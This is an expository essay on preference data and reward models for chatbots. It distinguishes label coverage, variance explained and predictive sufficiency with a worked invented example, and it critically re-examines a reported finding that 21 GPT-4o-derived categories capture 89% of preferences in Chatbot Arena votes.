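# Label coverage, variance explained and predictive sufficiency in claims that human preferences have few dimensions

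## Preference data and the claim that a few dimensions suffice

Preference data record which of several options people chose. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect such data in bulk by having people mark the better of two answers to the same question. They then train the model towards the kind of answer people pick. Researchers who study these records often conclude that human preference is low-dimensional, meaning that a short list of qualities is enough to describe what people want from an answer. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) reports that 21 categories account for more than 89% of the variation in preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites five groups of researchers for the observation that a population's varied preferences fit into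 a small number of shared directions.

If a few dimensions are enough to describe people's preferences, learning what someone wants should take fewer labelled examples. The usual training methods need thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, as Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and nobody will answer that many questions to personalize a chatbot. Their method assumes that users' preferences lie in a low-dimensional space and estimates a new user's place in it from about ten answers. In their test with real users, the adapted responses beat GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

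Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the case for personalising in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* with a hypothetical question on which 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves all users unhappy about half the time. A short list of named qualities would also let people see and correct what a model had inferred about them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) set out to build such a list in *From Weights to Words*.

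### Comparisons, embeddings and reward models

A *preference comparison* records a person's choice between two responses to the same prompt, which is the text the user typed. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the longer answer, and training uses only that choice. Some developers ask raters for more detail. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale on which raters said how much better one response was, but adds that almost everyone then reduces the grades to a winner and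 a loser.

A computer can process the two answers only as numbers. An *embedding* is the list of numbers by which a model represents a text, here the prompt together with one response. Liu and colleagues give a length of 768 numbers for the smallest version of GPT-2, 4,096 for the smallest LLaMA model they list and 12,288 for GPT-3. These numbers emerge in training without anyone assigning them a meaning, and a quality such as politeness usually affects many of them at once.

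A *reward model* is a model trained on preference comparisons to score responses by how much people would prefer them. Developers commonly build one from an existing language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. They then adjust a chatbot so that its responses earn higher rewards, in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

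People supply choices, though, and the model has to produce scores. The usual bridge between the two is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that response A beats response B equal to the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the difference is 1, so A should win with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons, not its absolute level. Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

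In the simplest version, the *linear reward*, every response has a set of features and every feature has a weight. The reward is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. For example, Lambert gives a pair of answers, the single word "Paris" and a sentence that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. In this illustration, which uses invented scores, the short answer has 0 for detail and 2 for brevity, and the long one has 2 for detail and 1 for brevity. Someone who puts a weight of 1 on each feature gives the short answer a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 3, and picks the long one 73% of the time. Someone who reads the same answers but puts a weight of 0.5 on detail and 2 on brevity gives the short answer 4 and the long one 3, and picks the long one only 27% of the time.

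In a working reward model, the features are the entries of the embedding, so there may be 4,096 weights to find, compared with two in the Paris example. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole list of weights as a direction in the space of embeddings, where people tend to prefer whichever response lies further along it. Having few dimensions is appealing because twenty yes-or-no answers from one user might be enough to estimate eight weights, but not 4,096 separate ones.

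The reward is always a single number, so every model of this kind is trivially one-dimensional. The dispute is about how much information is needed to compute that number. Lambert makes a more basic objection to using a single number at all, because people's preferences drift, depend on framing, and on complicated questions can be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of rewards can make the preferred option the more likely choice in all three comparisons. Any count of dimensions based on a Bradley-Terry reward assumes that such cycles are rare enough to ignore.

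### Responses, weights and reasons

The claim that preferences have few dimensions could refer to people's responses, the weights they put on features, or their reasons for choosing. The number of dimensions can differ among the three.

Under a linear reward, whatever two responses have in common cancels out when their rewards are subtracted. If every answer in a dataset is equally polite, the dataset can't show how much people care about politeness. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from the preferences its annotators express. What a dataset can measure depends on who or what wrote the responses. Answers from very similar chatbots will differ in few ways, so the number of dimensions found in such a dataset partly reflects how similar the chatbots are.

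*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a common case in which one user prefers a formal response to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and a reward model fitted to both users scores the two responses about equally, which suits neither. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models users separately, using an idea from recommender systems. It treats rewards as a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible response, where each cell holds the reward that person would give that response. No one could fill in the whole table, but if every row is a mixture of a few basic rows shared by everyone, a handful of mixing weights describes a person completely, and a newcomer's weights should take only a few comparisons to estimate.

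Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divide each person's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation from it. *Between-person variance* is the variance in how much different people weigh the same feature. If the deviations were all zero, this variance would be zero too, even if all 4,096 entries of the embedding mattered to everyone. Conversely, people can differ widely in how they weigh a feature that adds almost nothing to the variance among responses. Swearing is probably an example, since users may disagree about it sharply but chatbots rarely swear.

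The dimensions recovered from such a table are also unlabeled. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that the solution is not unique, because one can combine the basic reward functions into new ones and adjust everyone's weights to match without changing any predicted choice. A researcher who showed that eight dimensions suffice would therefore still not know what any of them represented. Evidence that preferences are easy to learn is not evidence that they are easy to inspect, or vice versa.

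A rater's reasons are the hardest to identify. The two answers about South Africa differed in accuracy, length and the presence of a caveat, and the comparison does not show which of these influenced the rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Small classes are a likely motive, but Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing in a standard Bradley-Terry model makes that explanation less plausible. This ambiguity has practical effects. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models have difficulty learning whether a mathematical answer is correct and rely instead on how detailed the solution looks.

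Barreto and colleagues remark that people often cannot fully explain why they prefer one thing to another. Much of the work on reasons has a language model supply them instead of asking people. Vodrahalli and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of responses and list preferences that could explain the human's choice. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also uses GPT-4o, but follows earlier work in fixing five headings beforehand: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The five dimensions in that paper were therefore chosen rather than found in the data. The reasons in such datasets are a model's guesses about what a person had in mind. The guesses may be good, but a tally of them reflects the model's vocabulary as well as the raters' motives.

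### A percentage of what?

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three quantities it measures. Wojtowicz and colleagues derived 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, with names such as conciseness, structure and depth, and report a "coverage" of about 6%. That figure is a share of the variance in the differences between embeddings, for pairs of responses drawn at random. The 89% for 21 categories is a share of the labels that GPT-4o produced when asked for reasons. Both figures could be correct for the same conversations, because an embedding encodes a lot about a text (its topic, wording and language) that no one would give as a reason for liking it.

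Most versions of the claim have one of three meanings. *Label coverage* is the share of recorded reasons, distinct labels or comparisons that falls under a chosen set of categories. *Variance explained* is the share of the total variance in a stated set of measurements that a few components or factors account for. A reduced description has *predictive sufficiency* if one can predict people's choices from it as well as from the full information.

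Researchers do not always distinguish label coverage, variance explained and predictive sufficiency, and the verbs they tend to use ("capture", "account for", "explain") fit all three. Vodrahalli and colleagues make a claim about label coverage but word it as a claim about variation. Luo and colleagues look for directions of large variance among embeddings and propose them as directions of preference, though they say the link is approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues are more careful than their use of "coverage" suggests, since they measure the share of variance explained and separately test predictions of people's choices.

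### The precedent from psychology

For decades, personality psychologists have argued about how many of a language's words for character fall under a few headings, how many factors account for the correlations among people's questionnaire answers, and whether a few broad traits predict what people do as well as a larger number of narrow ones. These are the same three meanings applied to character, and psychologists have had much longer to find out where each measure misleads.

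AI research draws directly on this history. Vodrahalli and colleagues call their result unsurprising and name three forerunners: the Myers-Briggs test, the Big Five (five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness) and the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire. *PACIFIC* (2026) scores both statements of preference and candidate answers to questions about them from 1 to 7 on each of the Big Five. The analogy is only a loose one, because traits describe how people differ, and their counterpart in preference data is how much weights vary between users. Reasons pooled over thousands of comparisons, with no record of who made each one, do not measure that variation.

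Shenfeld and colleagues also base their assumption of a low-dimensional space on a psychological study of music. Peter Rentfrow and colleagues had proposed that five factors underlie musical taste, which *Perceptual (but not acoustic) features predict singing voice preferences* lists as mellow, unpretentious, sophisticated, intense and contemporary. Five factors for music give some reason to look for a small number elsewhere, but they are weak evidence about what people want when they ask a chatbot for legal advice or working code.

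The research on music does give a reason to be wary of category labels. Psychologists long measured taste by asking people how much they liked each of a list of genres. *Musical Preferences are Linked to Cognitive Styles* objects that genres are labels the record industry made up over decades, and that "rock" covers both Billy Joel and AC/DC. Rentfrow, Goldberg and Levitin instead played people music and recorded their reactions. "Clarity", the most common of the 21 categories, may be the same kind of label, since 474 different entries in GPT-4o's original list ended up under it.

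## Three measures of low dimensionality and an example where they disagree

Real preference data don't show people's true weights, so it is hard to tell what a measure has missed. An invented dataset avoids this problem. Suppose it has 100 comparisons between two responses, A and B, which can differ in clarity, emoji use and topic vocabulary (one answer about bread might use chemistry terms and the other baking terms). Clarity differs by 1 point in 90 comparisons and is tied in the other 10. Emoji use differs by 1 point and topic vocabulary by 10 points in all 100. A difference is positive when A has more of the feature and negative when B does. Both signs are equally common and the features are independent, so knowing which response is clearer doesn't help predict which has more emoji. The counts stand for long-run proportions.

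The people in the example have linear rewards. Everyone gives clarity a weight of 3 and topic vocabulary a weight of 0. Half of them give emoji a weight of +1 and half give it −1, and both halves judge the same mix of comparisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, they always pick the response with the higher reward, where the Bradley-Terry model would only make that choice more likely. A's lead over B is then

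3 × (clarity difference) + (emoji weight) × (emoji difference)

and A wins whenever this is positive. If clarity differs, it contributes 3 points and emoji can add or subtract only 1, so the clearer response wins by 2 or 4 points. If clarity is tied, emoji alone settle the choice.

### Label coverage

Label coverage is a count divided by a count:

label coverage = (items under the chosen categories) / (all items)

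Label coverage depends on whether the items counted are comparisons, recorded reasons or distinct labels. If clarity is the only chosen category, it covers 90% of comparisons, because it is the deciding reason in 90 of the 100. Suppose an annotator instead records every feature that counted in the winner's favour, decisive or not. Clarity appears 90 times. Emoji appear 55 times, in all 10 ties on clarity and, by chance, in half of the other 90 comparisons. Clarity then covers 90 of 145 recorded reasons, or 62%. It covers 50% of distinct labels, because there are only two.

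The counts differ in real data too. Vodrahalli and colleagues list conciseness and relevance as categories that each apply to about 15% of comparisons. Yet 28 of the 4,469 distinct labels fall under conciseness and 202 fall under relevance, so relevance covers about seven times as many labels but about the same share of comparisons. Most comparisons in that dataset also fall under two categories, so adding up the categories' shares of comparisons does not give the share they cover together.

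### Variance explained

Variance explained starts from a table of measurements, here with a row for each comparison and a column for each feature difference. The variance of a column is the average squared distance of its entries from their mean. In the example, all three means are 0, so the variances are 0.9 for clarity, 1 for emoji and 100 for topic vocabulary. A *covariance matrix* has these variances on its diagonal. Each of its other cells indicates how far two features rise and fall together.

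A *principal component* is a direction in the data chosen to capture as much of the remaining variance as possible, and the variance along it is an *eigenvalue* of the covariance matrix. With p features there are p eigenvalues, written λ₁ to λₚ from largest to smallest. The first k components explain this share of the variance:

variance explained = (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / (λ₁ + … + λₚ)

Because the features are independent, the principal components are the features themselves, with eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.9. Topic vocabulary explains 100/101.9, or 98.1%, of the variance among responses. According to *Component retention in principal component analysis with application to cDNA microarray data*, researchers commonly keep enough components to explain a chosen share of the variance, between 70% and 95%. Researchers following that practice here would keep only topic vocabulary, the one feature that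 doesn't affect anyone's preferences.

The percentage also depends on units. If the vocabulary scale were ten times coarser, so that responses differed by 1 point on it, the topic's share would fall to 1/2.9, or about 34%, even though all the choices would stay the same.

The same formula gives a different result when each row of the table is a person and each column holds the weights for one feature. Everyone gives clarity a weight of 3, so that column has a variance of 0, as does the topic column. The emoji weights have a variance of 1. Emoji therefore account for all of the between-person variance, even though clarity matters most to every person.

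### Predictive sufficiency

Let X stand for all the information about a comparison, Y for which response wins, and R(X) for a reduced description, such as the clarity difference alone. P(Y | X) is the probability of each outcome given X. The reduced description is sufficient if, for every possible X,

P(Y | X) = P(Y | R(X))

so that someone who knows R(X) would not change their prediction on learning the rest of X. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, traces the idea to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who wrote in 1922 that a statistic should summarize "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". A sufficient description always exists, because keeping everything is trivially sufficient, as *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) points out. The aim is to find the one with the fewest dimensions.

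When a description falls short, log loss gives the size of the shortfall. The log loss for one choice is minus the logarithm, in base 2, of the probability that the predictor gave to the response that won. A predictor that was certain and right loses 0 bits, and a 50% guess loses 1 bit. Write H(Y | X) for the average log loss of the best possible predictor that knows X. The shortfall is then

H(Y | R(X)) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | R(X))

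The term on the right is the *conditional mutual information*, the information X still carries about Y once R(X) is known. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (Wang and Dai, 2026) proves this equality in a study of communication systems. The shortfall is never negative, and it is 0 exactly when the description is sufficient.

Sufficiency for accuracy is a weaker requirement than sufficiency for log loss. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, illustrates this with an invented task in which the label depends on one feature with eight values and not on the other 16 features. The upper four values usually go with one label and the lower four with the other, with exceptions 20% of the time for even values and 10% for odd ones. Knowing which half the value is in is enough to predict the more likely label, but giving the correct probability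 also requires knowing whether the value is even or odd. Likewise, a description of preferences that retained only the more popular response would be the same for Barreto and colleagues' question that splits users 51 to 49 as for one that splits them 99 to 1. It would lose no accuracy, but it would not show that almost half of the users in the first case were unhappy.

### The average person and each person

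A predictor that doesn't know who is choosing can only predict for the average person. In the example, such a predictor with all three feature differences assigns one response a probability of 100% when clarity differs. When clarity is tied, it assigns each response 50%, because the two halves of the population choose opposite responses. Clarity alone gives the same probabilities, so it is exactly sufficient for the average person, with a shortfall of 0 bits. Its accuracy is 95%, because it correctly predicts all 90 comparisons in which clarity differs and, by guessing, half of the other 10. Adding more features would not raise this accuracy while the chooser remained unknown.

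Sufficiency for each person is a stricter condition, which requires P(Y | X, U) = P(Y | R(X), U), where U is the person choosing. Clarity doesn't meet it, because in the 10 comparisons where clarity is tied, the emoji difference determines the choice of anyone whose taste is known. Clarity therefore misses 1 bit of information about the choice in 10% of comparisons, or 0.1 bits on average. Adding the emoji difference and each person's taste in emoji raises accuracy from 95% to 100%.

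The emoji difference and the person's taste help prediction only when both are known. If clarity is tied, knowing just one of them leaves the odds at 50%. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Multimodal Predictor Objects* (2026) gives the simplest form of this structure, in which two coin-flip variables are independent until a third is known, and then one determines the other exactly. A researcher who tested features one at a time on pooled data would discard emoji as irrelevant.

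The average emoji weight in the example is 0, but nobody has that weight. *PEBS* (2026) makes the same objection to ordinary reward models, which pool everyone's comparisons. Liu and colleagues see the central statistical problem as deciding whether to estimate an average utility, one for each subgroup, one for each person or some robust aggregate. A claim that a few features are sufficient is incomplete without that decision.

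Testing sufficiency with a reward model is tricky, even for the average person. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable log loss into two parts. The first is the shortfall defined above, the information lost when the embedding gives the same numbers to responses that people distinguish. The second arises because pooled preferences can be cyclic, and no set of rewards can reproduce a cycle. A cruder embedding can hide a cycle by merging some of its responses. In experiments on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A small reward model may therefore predict as well as a large one despite having lost information, because the large one could not turn that information into a consistent score.

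Conversely, poor accuracy from a few features does not show that the features were insufficient, because the model may have failed to use them. Wang and Dai distinguish information that never reached a predictor, information that the predictor's form prevents it from using, and information that it could have used with better training. For example, a model that adds one term for the emoji difference and another for the person's taste, but cannot multiply the two, has all the information it needs to predict the ties but gains nothing in log loss.

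### Why none of the measures implies another

The results for the three features are as follows.

| Feature | Deciding reason | Accuracy alone, chooser unknown | Share of variance among responses | Share of between-person variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 90% | 95% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Emoji use | 10% | 50% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Topic vocabulary | 0% | 50% | 98.1% | 0% |

High label coverage implies neither high variance explained nor good predictions. In the example, clarity decides 90% of choices but accounts for under 1% of the variance among responses and none of the variance between people. It predicts choices well only because everyone wants more of it. If half of the population preferred dense prose and gave clarity a weight of −3, clarity would still decide 90% of choices, but it would predict an unknown person's choices no better than chance. Vodrahalli and colleagues recognize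 that "conciseness" could mean wanting more or less of it, and they told GPT-4o to phrase each preference as wanting more. Once a tally has merged opposite preferences under one heading, though, the number of comparisons under that heading does not show how well it predicts choices.

Topic vocabulary accounts for 98.1% of the variance among responses, but it is never a reason for choosing and predicts at chance, so high variance explained implies neither label coverage nor predictive sufficiency. Adding emoji as a second component raises the variance explained to 99.1%, but accuracy is still 50%, or 55% for someone who knows each person's taste in emoji. The omitted component is clarity, which has the smallest eigenvalue of the three. In a 1968 passage that Cook quotes, the statistician David Cox warned that there was "no logical reason" why the outcome should not depend closely on the least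 important principal component. Van der Veen (2023) observes in *A note on the variance in principal component regression* that inspecting the eigenvalues cannot reveal such an omission.

Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey replied to worries of this kind that a malicious person could always invent an outcome to make the method look bad, but that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". The clarity example is invented, but milder cases are easy to find. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complex. The task required both features equally, and the network classified both perfectly on new data. Yet in the layer just before its output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the complex one for about 5%.

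Variance explained and predictive accuracy also disagree in preference data. The ten named dimensions that Wojtowicz and colleagues derived for moral dilemmas explained 15% of the variance in embedding differences, compared with about 26% for the first ten principal components. But when the researchers fitted both to the choices of 450 people, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately. For films, the named dimensions explained less than half as much variance as ten principal components, but the two predicted choices about equally well.

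Between-person variance is no better a guide, since emoji account for all of it but decide only 10% of choices. The size of the variance also doesn't show whether knowing a person's taste would improve predictions. If the emoji weights were +2.5 and +0.5 instead of +1 and −1, their variance would still be 1 and clarity would still decide whenever it differs, but everyone would resolve ties in favour of more emoji. A predictor using clarity and emoji would then get 100% of choices right without knowing who is choosing. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, distinguishes people who value the same things to different degrees from people whose tastes are reversed. Variance measures the size of individual differences but can't separate these cases. Higashi found no statistically detectable reversal in judgments of faces, but in one art dataset, 28% of raters had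 the opposite preference from the population between abstract and figurative work.

Predictive sufficiency does not imply high variance explained either. Clarity is sufficient for the average person but explains only 0.9% of the variance among responses. Clarity and emoji together are sufficient for each person, once their tastes are known, but explain only 1.9%. Nor does sufficiency imply high label coverage. If clarity were tied in 90 comparisons and differed in only 10, it would still be exactly sufficient for the average person, since emoji would not help to predict an unknown person's choice, but it would be the deciding reason in only 10% of choices. Sufficiency for each person does not imply high coverage either. If the clearer response always happened to be the longer one, length could replace clarity in every prediction without being anyone's reason for choosing. The substitution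 would fail once a chatbot produced long, unclear answers.

### When the measures agree

Components that explain exactly 100% of the variance among responses have discarded nothing, so they are sufficient for any prediction that the full information allows. This guarantee does not hold even at 99%, as the example of topic and emoji shows.

Label coverage and accuracy agree under stricter conditions. Every comparison must have a single deciding reason, and the labels must record it correctly. The covered feature must decide every comparison in which it differs, everyone must agree on whether more of it is better, and it must be impossible to predict the remaining comparisons better than by guessing. Under these conditions, if the categories cover a share C of comparisons, accuracy is C + (1 − C)/2. For the clarity feature, C is 0.9, so accuracy is 0.9 + 0.05, or 95%.

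The weights link variance explained to prediction. Cook's *Rejoinder* (2007), a reply to commentators on the lecture, gives a formula in which the first component's share of the variance in an outcome depends on its squared weight multiplied by its eigenvalue. If the outcome is one person's reward difference, the products are 9 × 0.9 = 8.1 for clarity, 1 × 1 = 1 for emoji and 0 × 100 = 0 for topic vocabulary. Clarity therefore accounts for 8.1/9.1, or 89%, of the variance in that person's rewards. These shares would match the shares of variance among responses only if every feature had the same squared weight. The 89% is close to clarity's label coverage of 90% only by coincidence. If clarity's weight were 30, its share of the variance in rewards would be 99.9%, but it would still decide 90 choices and predict 95% of choices.

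Cook also describes a model under which the leading principal components are sufficient. Applied to preferences, it requires that among the comparisons A wins, the feature differences vary independently and by the same amount in every direction, and likewise among those B wins. The only direction with extra variance is then the one that separates A's wins from B's, so it is the first principal component. The example is far from meeting this condition, since among the comparisons A wins, the variance is 0.09 for clarity, 1 for emoji and 100 for topic vocabulary. Embeddings of chatbot responses are unlikely to meet it either, because they also encode differences in subject and wording that vary widely whichever response people prefer.

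## Label coverage: the finding that 21 categories capture 89% of preferences

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that 21 categories capture more than 89% of preferences. This is a claim about label coverage, and they published enough of their counts for readers to check it. Their data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, the group behind the site, gathered about 33,000 conversations with 20 models between April and June 2023 and described them in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

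### From votes to categories

Vodrahalli and colleagues kept the English conversations with a single question and a clear winner, which left 18,319 comparisons. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the question, both answers and the user's choice, and prompted it for the "most likely stylistic reason(s)" behind the choice. GPT-4o generated a few short labels and a more detailed version of each. In one case the label was "conciseness" and the detail was "Single-line lambda function", a very compact way of writing code.

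The word "stylistic" steers GPT-4o away from substantive reasons, such as one answer being right and the other wrong, although accuracy was still the third most common category. GPT-4o was also told which answer had won before it generated reasons, and the procedure does not test whether it could have justified the opposite choice just as convincingly. Wojtowicz and colleagues reduce this problem by asking a model for reasons to choose each option.

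After minor text cleanup, Vodrahalli and colleagues had 4,469 distinct labels. GPT-4o grouped similar labels under a common name, working repeatedly through random batches of fewer than 250, until every label belonged to one of 230 categories. The researchers then dropped every category that appeared in less than 1% of comparisons (about 183 comparisons), which left 21. Clarity appears in 48% of comparisons, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, conciseness and relevance in 15% each, engagement in 11% and innovation in 5%. The other 14 categories each appear in between 1% and about 4%.

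The researchers attribute part of this pattern to the dataset. Many of the questions were technical, and many of the chatbots were small and weak, so clear and accurate answers stood out. In a repeat with the chatbots of 2026, clarity might well be a less common reason for preferring an answer, because fewer answers would lack it.

### What the 89% is a share of

Vodrahalli and colleagues describe the 89% in three ways. In the abstract, it is a share of "preference variation across individuals". In the description of the method, it is a share of all 4,469 distinct labels. In the caption of a pipeline diagram, it is a share of the original dataset.

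The published tables rule out 89% as the share of distinct labels. They list 2,752 labels in the 21 categories, or 62% of the 4,469 total, with counts ranging from 474 for clarity to 15 for humor. The remaining 1,717 labels must belong to the 209 categories that the researchers dropped. The researchers may have excluded some labels from the total, since the merging prompt let GPT-4o return an error for a label that combined several preferences. Excluding about 1,380 such labels would raise the share to 89%. But the researchers refer explicitly to all 4,469 labels and describe the merging as continuing until every item had a category.

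The 89% fits better as a share of label occurrences, which counts a label every time GPT-4o used it, so a common label such as "clarity" contributes far more than one that came up once. The percentages of comparisons for the 21 categories add up to 194%, or about 1.9 categories per comparison. If these made up 89% of all occurrences, each comparison would have about 2.2 labels in total, which agrees with the researchers' remark that most comparisons have two. But 89% could also be the share of comparisons with at least one of the 21 categories. It is hard to tell which reading is right without knowing how often the categories overlap.

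The tables also do not all seem to use the same denominator. The researchers sorted the conversations into 21 topics by the same method and with the same 1% cut-off. The topic percentages add up to exactly 100%, even though 53 smaller topics were dropped, and four of the remaining topics are below 1%. The percentages are probably shares of the conversations left after the cut, not of all 18,319.

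The 89% figure is probably right as a measure of how often GPT-4o used labels that fall under the 21 categories. It is wrong as a share of distinct labels, and nothing in the study supports using it to describe variation across individuals.

### Why a count of labels is not a variance

Coverage measures how often a reason appears, not how much it varies between comparisons. If GPT-4o had given "helpfulness" as a reason in every comparison, helpfulness would cover 100% of comparisons but have zero variance.

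One could code each category as 1 when it applies to a comparison and 0 when it doesn't. Its variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the share of comparisons it applies to. For clarity that gives 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.25, and for efficiency, the rarest of the 21, about 0.01. With all 230 categories coded this way, one could calculate the share of total variance that the 21 account for, but Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report such a calculation. They call their categories a "low-rank" set and a "canonical basis", terms from linear algebra, and compare them to eigenfaces, a small set of standard faces from which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland could approximately rebuild photographs of many people. Turk and Pentland found their standard faces by computing principal components, whereas the 21 categories come from merging and counting.

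Even the variance of the coded labels would be variance among comparisons, not among people. The dataset does allow some analysis of individuals. According to LMSYS, each conversation has an anonymized user ID, and there are over 13,000 users. That averages about 2.5 conversations each, though a few people voted much more often. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) picked two users with contrasting tastes, who had cast 9 and 12 votes, and had a language model extract three principles from each user's votes. The principles helped a model reproduce the votes of the user they came from but did not transfer well to the other user. This is only a demonstration, because there were too few votes to set any aside for testing.

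The pipeline behind the 21 categories processes each comparison separately and doesn't group them by user. Clarity's 48% could therefore mean that every user cares about clarity about half the time, or that about half of users always care about it and the rest never do. The difference matters for personalizing a chatbot, because users differ in how much they care about clarity only in the second case.

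### How merging and the cut-off set the number

The number of categories depends on how broadly GPT-4o merged the labels. Its instructions included examples, such as changing "brevity" to "concise", keeping "clarity", and changing "adherence to user request" to "follows instructions". All three resulting names are among the final 21 categories. GPT-4o might have chosen them anyway, since they are obvious ways to describe an answer, but the study does not include a run without the examples.

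Some of the groupings are odd. The detailed preferences under clarity include "Situational Awareness" and "Visual or Spatial Imagery". "Engagement with Humor" is under engagement and "Relevance and Accuracy" is under relevance, although humor and accuracy have their own categories. Psychologists have to make the same kind of decision when they sort trait words into groups. Broad categories raise coverage because a rare label counts as covered if it joins a large category but not if it stays in a small one. A single category called "better answer" would cover everything. Without merging, most of the 4,469 labels would presumably be too rare to pass the 1% cut-off.

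The cut-off matters as much as the merging. The table below shows coverage at higher cut-offs, recalculated from the published counts. The last column is calculated assuming that the 21 categories cover 89% of label occurrences and that each category occurs at most once per comparison.

| Minimum share of comparisons | Categories kept | Share of distinct labels | Estimated share of label occurrences |
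|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 62% | 89% |
| 2% | 13 | 52% | 84% |
| 5% | 7 | 38% | 75% |
| 10% | 6 | 36% | 72% |

A cut-off of 2% would give 13 categories that capture 84% of preferences. A cut-off of 10%, the default minimum in *Inverse Constitutional AI* for the share of comparisons to which a principle must apply, would give 6 categories that capture 72%. A fairly small number of categories covers most of what GPT-4o wrote whichever cut-off one picks, but there is no sharp break in the numbers that would make 21 a more natural choice than 13 or 6.

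### One axis or two

GPT-4o had to phrase every preference as wanting more of something, so preferences for short answers and for long answers became separate categories, even though conciseness and thoroughness may be two ends of a single axis.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. It presents a toolkit in which a language model marks which of two responses has more of a given trait, and these marks are compared with people's votes. Each trait's score, from −1 to 1, is its agreement with the votes beyond chance multiplied by the share of comparisons where the trait applies. On data from Chatbot Arena, "more verbose" scored 0.16 and "more concise" scored −0.09. On MultiPref, the scores for one expert annotator were 0.30 and −0.26. The signs are opposite in both datasets, as expected if the two traits mostly measure the same thing in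 opposite directions, but the sizes differ, so the traits are not perfect opposites. "Concise" probably also suggests saying the same thing in fewer words, and an answer can be thorough without padding.

Merging the two categories into one axis for length and detail would leave 20 categories with the same coverage. The merged axis would apply to between 39% and 54% of comparisons, depending on how often GPT-4o gave both reasons. Other pairs among the 21, such as thoroughness and "informative", may overlap as well. The number of categories equals the number of dimensions only if the categories are distinct, and Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report how strongly they correlate.

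A single axis can also have higher coverage than all 21 categories together and still predict choices only slightly better than chance. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al.) tested the principle of selecting the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. A language model judged that the principle applied to 97% of them, because one answer is nearly always longer than the other. The principle picked the winner in only 57% of the comparisons where it applied.

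The 97% and 15% coverage figures for conciseness can both be correct because they count different things. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a principle covers a comparison if it favours either answer, whether or not people chose that answer. A GPT-4o label covers a comparison only if GPT-4o identified it as a reason for the actual choice.

### Other models and other instructions

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a list of principles depends on the model that writes it. They had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini extract principles from the same PRISM data, then used the same procedure to choose the most useful ones from each. A language model predicted people's held-out choices with 65.7% accuracy when guided by DeepSeek's list and 66.0% when guided by GPT-4o-mini's. The lists worked about equally well but had little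 in common, so the data did not single out one set of principles. DeepSeek's list included showing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character, while GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow.

Models also disagree about when a principle applies. When Clifford and colleagues gave pairs of models the same principles, the models agreed in 83% of cases on whether a principle was relevant to a comparison. A single model run twice agreed with itself in 87% of cases. When both models considered a principle relevant, they still disagreed 28% of the time about which answer it favoured. The 89% coverage figure comes from one run of one model, so this variation alone gives it an error margin, which Vodrahalli and colleagues do not estimate.

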